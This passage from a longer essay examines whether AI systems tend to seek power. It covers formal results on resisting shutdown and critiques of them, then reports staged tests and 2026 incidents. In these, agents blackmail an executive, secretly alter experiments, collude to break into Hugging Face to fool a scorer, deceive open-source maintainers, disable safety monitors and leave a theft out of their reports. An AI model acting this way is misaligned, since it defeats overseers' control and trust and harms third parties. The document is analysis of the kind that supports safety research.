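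More power isn't always worth having, either. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which a system can go to a state that leads to three final states or to one that leads to only two of those three. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the first state has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the first state is a detour if either of the two shared final states has the highest reward, so going there is optimal only a third of the time.

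### Systems that score only their next output

The pull disappears if the system doesn't look ahead. Suppose it has to pass through an intermediate state with reward *r* before it reaches *A*, *B* or *C*. Write *s* for the reward of *off* and *M* for the highest of the three final rewards. After we scale both totals by 1 − *γ*, shutting down is worth *s* and staying on is worth

(1 − *γ*)*r* + *γM*

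If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that *s* falls below any given number in that range is the number itself. The probability that staying on is better is therefore the average value of the expression above. The average of *r* is 1/2 and the average of *M*, the highest of three draws, is 3/4, so the probability is

(1 − *γ*)/2 + 3*γ*/4 = 1/2 + *γ*/4

At *γ* = 0 this is exactly 50%, however many states lie further ahead. It is 62.5% at *γ* = 0.5 and approaches 75% as *γ* approaches 1.

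Suppose the software that balances a local power network saves 100 units every evening. An engineer plans to turn it off tomorrow, but it could postpone the shutdown to the end of the month by giving up 5 units tonight. If its objective counts only tonight's savings, postponing loses 5 units. If the objective counts savings over 30 evenings, postponing gains 29 × 100 = 2,900 units in exchange for the same 5 units.

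The case for tools relies on this difference. Drexler's translation service is scored on the page it is translating, and nothing that happens next week can raise that score. As long as this remains true, making the service more capable gives it no reason to resist being turned off.

Developers can lose this protection without meaning to, because it depends more on how far ahead a system's objective reaches than on whether the product looks like a service. If a company trains a chatbot on whether users come back the following week, the score for each answer depends on later events. A program that repeatedly calls a planner with the same goal also makes later events matter, because each suggestion may be one step in a month-long plan even though the planner stops after every answer.

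### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal, that real-world systems usually can't observe everything that matters, and that the theorem does not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. The assumption of optimality turned out to be the easiest of these limits to relax.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved that the tendency to seek power extends to a wide range of retargetable decision-makers, including any whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can direct it toward different outcomes.

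The four-state case shows why the system doesn't have to be optimal. A system that always heads for the state with the *lowest* reward also stays on with probability 3/4, because the lowest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four states. So does a system that picks a state at random. The result comes from the number of possible targets, and intelligence only affects whether the system reaches its target.

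*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to machine learning. To the extent that trained systems optimise the reward function they were trained on, the theory predicts that they will tend to seek power for most settings of that function. But developers don't choose settings at random, and a reward function they design to make the system accept shutdown can be an exception.

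Suppose the rewards again lie between 0 and 1, and the developers add a bonus to *off*. A bonus of 0.5 cuts the probability that staying on is optimal from 75% to about 27%. A bonus of 1 cuts it to zero, even if staying on gives access to a million states, because none of them can have a higher reward than *off*. The theorem doesn't rule out building such a system. In practice, though, a system that values being off above everything else would turn itself off instead of working. If the bonus applies only when a person asks for the shutdown, the system has a reason to provoke the request.

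We can also infer less from training about how a system will act in new situations than in familiar ones. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theorem to trained agents in a 2023 paper that Thorstad cites, and this gap is one reason training may not remove the problem. Suppose training has reliably made *off* worth 0.9. The system is then deployed somewhere new, where staying on gives access to three unfamiliar states whose rewards are still random draws between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With ten unfamiliar states it is 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. On this model, a system that accepts shutdown in the laboratory could resist it later without any change in what it learned in training.

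The calculation assumes that the system values unfamiliar outcomes at random. If training has made it dislike outcomes that involve disobeying its operators, the fifty new states won't be fifty independent chances of trouble. Thorstad's criticism is strongest against this assumption.

### Thorstad's case against the strong version

Thorstad starts from a version of the argument by Joe Carlsmith, who has written some of its most careful formulations. It makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

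1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity.
6. Such disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

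Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for the third and fourth claims depend on the strong version of instrumental convergence. He first looks at the informal defence that we will deploy many misaligned systems and that such systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power.

He accepts that some misalignment is likely, but misalignment can be minor, as in a system that values green tea slightly too much. The argument depends on systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value some other goal so strongly that it outweighs everything people would lose. In the power-network example, the system would have to give harm a weight like 0.02 rather than 0.9.

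People who expect severe misalignment can point to real training failures. One simulated agent was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and open chests, but when placed where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems. He expects a model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge to make fewer and less extreme mistakes of this kind.

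He illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can run medical trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence that language models understand instructions better than the system in Russell's story. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had the opportunity, since the grid software could predict that its operators would object to cutting off the clinic and still do it. Thorstad's prediction that misalignment will shrink as training broadens is reasonable, but researchers need to test it in experiments with real models, and asking a model about its intentions is only a small part of that testing.

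### Whether the theorem supports takeover

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that the theorem is about systems avoiding shutdown, whereas the disputed premise is that systems will try to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they don't prove it.

This is correct, but resistance to shutdown matters even in a system with no interest in taking over. People deal with many other failures by turning the system off, and the prospect of shutdown also deters an indifferent system from harming them. Shutdown would work less well as a remedy and as a deterrent if the system had a reason to resist it.

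The second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the system can move among but never leave. In each one it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the outside world has 3, the reasoning that gave a 3/4 chance of staying on now gives a 97% chance of entering Dreamland. If we trust this way of counting states, we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if we think a sensible system would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the result depended on how we divided up the states, and it gave us no reason to expect resistance to shutdown.

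Dreamland is a serious problem for any argument that only counts states, but we can avoid it by assuming that a system cares only about what happens in the outside world. Entering Dreamland and shutting down then have the same result, because the world carries on without the system either way. A system that stays on can usually get roughly that result by doing nothing, and it can get other results too. Its options therefore include the ones it would have after shutdown, however many states the diagram contains. But this reply requires an assumption about what the system cares about, and the theorem was meant to avoid assumptions of that kind.

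Thorstad's third objection is that shuffling a system's values can produce values it was unlikely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives an equally good mathematical function, but that doesn't mean he could easily have preferred robbery. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most shuffled versions of his values favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to be a criminal than before. Likewise, a system that can learn values even imperfectly may have very little chance of ending up with most of the shuffled versions.

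This is the most damaging of the three, because the count gives a probability only if training is about equally likely to produce each version, which hardly anyone believes. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem still supports the claim that if training leaves a system's values largely to chance, the system will probably resist shutdown. It doesn't show how much training leaves to chance, which depends on the methods used.

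Thorstad may still be arguing against a stronger claim than his opponents need. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be *likely* to seek catastrophic power, but one sufficiently capable system seeking it would be enough. If people deploy very many systems, even a small chance in each may be too much. Thorstad could fairly answer that even a small chance needs an argument, and that the theorems don't give a probability, large or small.

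### What follows from goals chosen at random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants what Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. He thinks it is fair to doubt that an AI's desires would be random, since a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary, but he assumes it to see how far Bostrom's conclusion would follow.

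When Sia faces a single choice between two acts, with no later decisions, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the acts are. For example, we can't predict whether she would rather keep calculating the digits of π or take a break to turn humanity into computer parts. She might want the extra digits that the parts would eventually let her calculate, but she might also dislike interrupting her work. The second desire is possible because in Gallow's model she can care about how a result comes about as well as about the result.

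With three or more acts, she leans toward those that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to lead to one outcome is worth whatever Sia's random desires assign to that outcome, which may be extremely high or extremely low. An act that might lead to any of several outcomes is worth an average, and averages are less extreme. In Gallow's normal model, the spread of an act's possible values is proportional to

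√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … )

where the *p*'s are the probabilities of its outcomes. For a certain outcome this is 1. For four equally likely outcomes it is √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2. The act with the wider spread is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts have chances of 38%, 33% and 29%.

This doesn't obviously favour Bostrom's list. Becoming smarter may leave more to chance, because Sia doesn't know what she will choose afterwards. Staying alive may also leave more to chance if she is an unusually disruptive agent.

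When one decision leads to others, Gallow finds two further biases. Sia tends to keep her current desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to choose acts that give her more choices later, which agrees with the four-state calculation. But Gallow denies that these amount to a bias toward survival or power. Thorstad, discussing Gallow's work, notes that disempowering people could remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

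Other philosophers dispute even the parts of Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it still has. Their argument may be right about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring about software. A planner that scores every option by its current objective will give a low score to any future in which it pursues something else, whether or not a philosopher would call it irrational to switch. (There are exceptions. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants to press the left button as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one switches her back. She can keep her goal only by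 never pressing the left button, so changing her goals is the best way to achieve them.)

Nate Sharadin asks a more basic question in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* about what it means for something to promote a goal. Bostrom's argument depends on an answer, and Sharadin doubts that accounts based on probability or on fit can support a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

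### A narrower defence

The most useful reply to the sceptics is by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who concedes a good deal to them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney thinks the claim that power is a convergent goal contains an important truth, and he tries to state it without assuming much about an agent's goals or surroundings.

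Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with their probabilities. In the simplest sense, an agent gains power when it can bring about all its old lotteries and at least one more. He proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the old one in every direction, so that the agent could do a little better whatever it wanted, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

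Survival usually counts as a gain in this sense, with some idealisation, because a living agent can do nothing and so leave each outcome as likely as if it had died. Free information also counts, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may count if they help with every goal, though Tarsney considers this a looser fit.

In real choices, each option usually closes off something that another would leave open. Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can predict behaviour in every choice without more information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two kinds of power. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

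| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one thing it dislikes, while the other wants a better chance of the one thing it likes. Someone who knew nothing about an agent's goals couldn't say which kind of power it would want.

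The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can try to gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that cares about outcomes, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as good. But if success is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0, and not trying is worth *v*, an agent that maximises expected value will try only if its chance of success is greater than *v*. For example, an agent that expects 0.9 without trying needs a chance above 90%, while one that expects 0.01 would try with a 2% chance.

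This makes the argument most relevant to a system that has a real chance of controlling nearly everything and little to gain from staying within its role. Tarsney expects it to be much less informative about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want.

Even if an agent seeks power, it needn't take any from people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost anything. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open how often this would be true of AI and people.

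Tarsney also allows that an agent might dislike seeking power as such. If developers could reliably train that dislike into a system, it might turn down power that would help with its other goals, much as Thorstad turns down the bank robbery. Tarsney doesn't claim that such training will be hard, but he thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

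## What experiments and incidents show about AI motives

Researchers can't deduce from a theorem what motives training has given a particular model, so they have to watch what models do, both in staged scenarios and in incidents where an agent did something its operators hadn't planned. Even then, motives are hard to observe. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this "chain of thought" is usually the best evidence of why an agent did something. But the chain of thought is also model output, and it may leave out what actually determined the choice.

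### Blackmail in a made-up company

Anthropic ran the best-known staged test, the 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" study, on 16 models from several developers. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes how each model acted as an agent at a fictional company with access to email, where it found a threat to replace it or a conflict with its assigned goal. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs.

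The researchers deliberately left the agent few alternatives, so the 96% rate is almost no guide to how often an assistant would blackmail somebody at a real company. The result still matters for the argument about hatred, because the agent did not need a grudge against the executive. Blackmail was a way to keep its place or its goal, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

The model may simply have continued a familiar story from the human writing it was trained on, in which a machine learns it is about to be replaced and has a way to prevent it. If so, the study is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, though the same behavior could still harm a real executive.

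Newer models do much better on the original test. In May 2026, Anthropic described changes to its training and reported that several later models hadn't attempted blackmail. It also warned that these models might have learned about the test beforehand, and that good results on it didn't guarantee good behavior in other situations. Even 100 runs without blackmail can't rule out a rate of 2% or 3%, since a model with a 3% rate would have about a 5% chance of producing that result (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

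A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested different scenarios, again all simulated, including code sabotage, help with covering up fraud, and encouraging people to leak confidential information. In one research scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and hid 11 of them. Once, it altered files so that an experiment seemed to be working when the intended change had never been applied.

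With only 20 runs, an observed rate of 95% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. The researchers also chose scenarios likely to expose faults, and they warn against using the results to rank models by safety. They distinguish helping a user do something harmful from acting against the user's instructions. An agent that helps its boss hide a fraud is being obedient, so preventing this depends partly on controlling the boss. The agent that secretly altered the experiment is closer to what people fear from AI.

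### Malice learned from bad code

The blackmail in Anthropic's study served a purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, summarises a stranger result that Betley and colleagues reported the same year and called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues took models that developers had already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples, in this case ones where an assistant's answers contained code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model.

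Models trained on secure code didn't turn toxic, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational. So the apparent reason for writing the insecure code must matter. A plausible explanation is that the model learned what sort of assistant would slip security holes into a trusting user's program, and then answered other questions as that sort of assistant would. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of the model's safety training. Erosion may be part of the cause, but if it were the only cause, the educational examples should have done some of the same damage.

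Zador and LeCun argued that AI has no evolved drive to dominate, and Yudkowsky replied that harm could come as a by-product of some other goal. The toxic answers had neither origin, so they fit neither side's argument well. In the power-network example, they correspond to a negative weight on harm to people, which appeared although the training examples were only about code. Models can learn about malice, as well as kindness, from human writing.

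However, the experiments mostly test how models answer questions. A model that gives a vicious reply might not carry out a vicious plan over several days using tools. Researchers also had to train the model on bad examples, and a company that tested such a model before release would probably notice the change. Emergent misalignment therefore shows one way that something like hostility can get into a system, but it gives little reason to think that today's commercial agents have it.

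### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the real incidents involve *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. The biggest so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

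OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, which proves that it got in. Under the instructions, no other method counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

The test's designers had unintentionally included many impossible tasks, 30% to 40% of the total by their estimate. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave one another messages.

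About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On average, each of the 198 unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as each of the 700 tasks that some model had solved.

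The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, saw some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

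### What the agents were after

OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task in the test. The agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

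Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get around a check they believed the scorer made. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and an agent could have received full marks by handing in its answer.

The investigators also had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

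| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier records were the main reason for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues often found these two reasons hard to tell apart and didn't have time to check the classification closely, so their account may differ less from OpenAI's than it seems to.

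The list doesn't include ill will towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, and that it behaved somewhat cautiously.

The table somewhat supports instrumental convergence, since two thirds of the agents were interested in infrastructure or credentials that might be useful for many purposes. The agents' attitude to their own survival fits less well. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, and in some cases end their run, so that other agents could learn something. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents like this one often thought they were giving up very little because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. An agent with more to lose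 might have refused, and a few did hesitate.

It's less obvious why an agent with its own task would help strangers. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams when they have a tool for it, and believes this habit spread to situations where they weren't supposed to communicate. Customers want agents that cooperate and don't give up, but both qualities made this incident worse.

### How training rewarded cheating

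OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original and copied it, and the scoring system rewarded the agent. Another had to publish a post that showed a particular time, on a site with no way to set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

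These are real cases of the shortcut problem, which arises whenever graders miss some of the cheating. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing them that a problem is solved. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. It adds that people often want an agent to find clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish those from cheating during training.

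OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and the longer they could reason, the more likely they were to join the others. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the company's findings, the behaviour emerged more than two months before the break-in, and the company considered it a failure of alignment as much as security.

The incident also bears on emergent misalignment. Training had repeatedly rewarded the main model for cheating, and Wijk and colleagues describe agents that cheated on an enormous scale but helped one another and had no apparent wish to hurt anyone. One might have expected such training to make the model dishonest in every respect and perhaps malicious. The comparison is loose, because this is only one model and nobody asked it the general questions that exposed the toxic models.

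### Agents that objected

The agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one noted. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test.

A few agents acted on their doubts. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using its unauthorized access. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and first asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent seems to have dropped it.

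Of the 533 agents active in the group while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined it. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One agent's reasoning was more typical: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Steven Pinker expected an intelligent system to understand what people meant, and these agents largely did, but that understanding had little influence on what they did next. In the terms of the clinic example, they behaved as if they gave other people's interests some weight, but far too little. The vetoed email suggests the weight was at least large enough to rule out some actions.

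### The limits of a six-day inquiry

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed with the company on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from what they published. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark. They disclose in footnotes that they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say there that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

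The amount of material was a bigger difficulty. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made errors the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so they suspect their picture of the agents' reasoning is too charitable. They also can't rule out that the model deceived them.

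The figures for scale are fairly reliable, because the investigators estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. The findings on motive are less reliable. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent researchers to be able to study such questions by running the models and examining the training data, but Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model.

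### Deception in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that the test didn't allow.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages aren't reliable rates, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

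That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, meaning software that anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the people who maintained the project and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

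Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. AISI concluded that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task", which is close to what Yudkowsky's side has long predicted. Errors in some prompts also made the agent believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But these errors don't explain all the misbehavior, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

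AISI can't say how far the agent believed that the people it was deceiving were real, and the evidence so far is mixed. An agent that knows they are real and carries on has a worse fault than one that mistakes the whole internet for part of the exercise, though that mistake is also dangerous.

### Counting the incidents

Single cases don't show how common this behaviour is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which had 44 entries in June 2026, is the most systematic collection. It includes only cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived somebody about it. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely.

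Some AI agents have cheated in ways that look very human. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that one agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was finished. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its own margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

The 44 cases don't show how often such behavior occurs or how many cases there have been in total. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating. Anthropic's published safety reports supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which may only mean that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors do. A better indication of frequency is METR's finding, quoted in the same article, that 16% of the successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Those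 tasks were unusually difficult, so cheating should be less common in ordinary work.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

In September 2026, METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing whose title began with "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to this language in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Calling the system rogue draws attention away from the people who gave it the tools and the access.

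Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also puts the responsibility on people. He points out that OpenAI's agents escaped containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. But he thinks nobody was monitoring the agents properly in any of these cases.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks better test design won't be enough. Agents from several companies have chosen routes their operators hadn't authorised, and he notes that those companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this but still haven't managed to.

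These readings are largely compatible. An incident can happen both because people left weak safeguards in place, as Mitchell and Martin emphasize, and because an AI tried to get past them, as Hobbhahn emphasizes. None of the three attributes the incidents to malice.

Mitchell's summary does go wrong on one point, as does LeCun's similar remark about the summer's incidents. OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit one flaw in one piece of software, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The security writer Bruce Schneier has a more accurate term. In Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he calls it "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that the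 wisher never wanted. (His headline says "rogue" anyway.)

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. The agents don't have to be hostile. METR judged that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026, but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months.

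The two camps differ most over the future. If bad test design is the main cause, incidents should become rare once companies set solvable tasks, restrict internet access and watch their agents. If training keeps rewarding agents for getting results by any route, incidents should keep turning up in new places. Impossible tasks were heavily involved in the OpenAI incidents, which favours the first view, and a later case does too. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a BleepingComputer report of November 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave about 40 agents the impossible task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. Nobody told them to attack anything, but they tried more than 200 times to access the scoring records of Epoch AI, which runs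 the mathematics benchmark, and some posed as its staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

Other evidence favours the second view. The British agent misbehaved even when it could have solved its task properly. OpenAI wiped the agents' first message system in early July, and agents built another within days. Impossible tasks make this behaviour much more likely, but they don't seem to be necessary for it.

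Some misbehaviour fits neither account well. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through examples of how to use web pages, found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip. The police system treated the tip as spam. Exame notes that the instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms. The agent gained nothing from the false tip and had no obstacle to get around, so its behaviour looks more like carelessness than a deliberate scheme.

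### Safeguards in the tests and in ordinary use

OpenAI and AISI both wanted to measure the most their models could do, so they switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. OpenAI's agents also ran without the standing instructions that tell its products to stay within bounds, or a second model to review risky actions before they happen.

OpenAI later used ExploitGym to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. Using the instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its earlier level. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. This is good news for users, especially because the measures required fairly few resources. But the results are preliminary and come from OpenAI, which had just studied how its agents failed on this test.

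Even if the attack rate fell a hundredfold, some attacks would still be likely if enough agents ran. The rate should be far lower in ordinary use, though, because most everyday jobs are much easier than ExploitGym.

AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. METR believes that most of its 24 publicly reported incidents happened during real use, but few were nearly as serious as the break-in. None of the 44 incidents involved an agent that effectively disabled its monitors, and METR thought that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) has since weakened that reassurance. It describes two October cases from internal coding work, for which OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

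Filters against hacking don't help much when the job has nothing to do with hacking. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in training was working on a cryptocurrency program and needed some test currency, which has no real value. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* recounts that the model found some in someone else's account, considered whether using it was ethical, and decided that the owner had effectively abandoned it. Its final report left out where the currency had come from. OpenAI discovered this three months later, and a customer who read only the report would have had no reason to check the currency's source.

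## How being built into infrastructure changes the danger

The agents in the incidents of 2026 could move only files and messages. Software inside a power station or an aircraft can move heavy machinery, but the machinery also limits what the software can do, so the added danger may be smaller than it seems.

### What holds embedded software back

A pump controller may accept only two commands, to speed up and to slow down, within the motor's range. If engineers replaced its program with the most capable model in the world and gave the model no other connection, the worst it could do is run the pump badly. The hardware would then enforce the narrow permissions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

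Differences between machines also limit the damage an attack can do. Stuxnet, a program that attackers used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, according to the security company Symantec. But the attackers had designed it to interfere only with certain Siemens controllers attached to certain motor drives, so it caused physical damage almost nowhere else. AI may weaken this protection. If a specialist needs four weeks to learn how to attack one plant, a thousand different plants would take about 77 years of work. If an AI agent needed one day per plant, a hundred copies would finish in ten days, although they would still have trouble testing an attack without the equipment.

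Physical interlocks don't depend on software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, whatever the control program does. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows what can happen without such interlocks. The manufacturer had dropped the hardware interlocks of an earlier model and relied on software, and between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. The earlier model had one of the same software errors, but in that machine the error only blew fuses.

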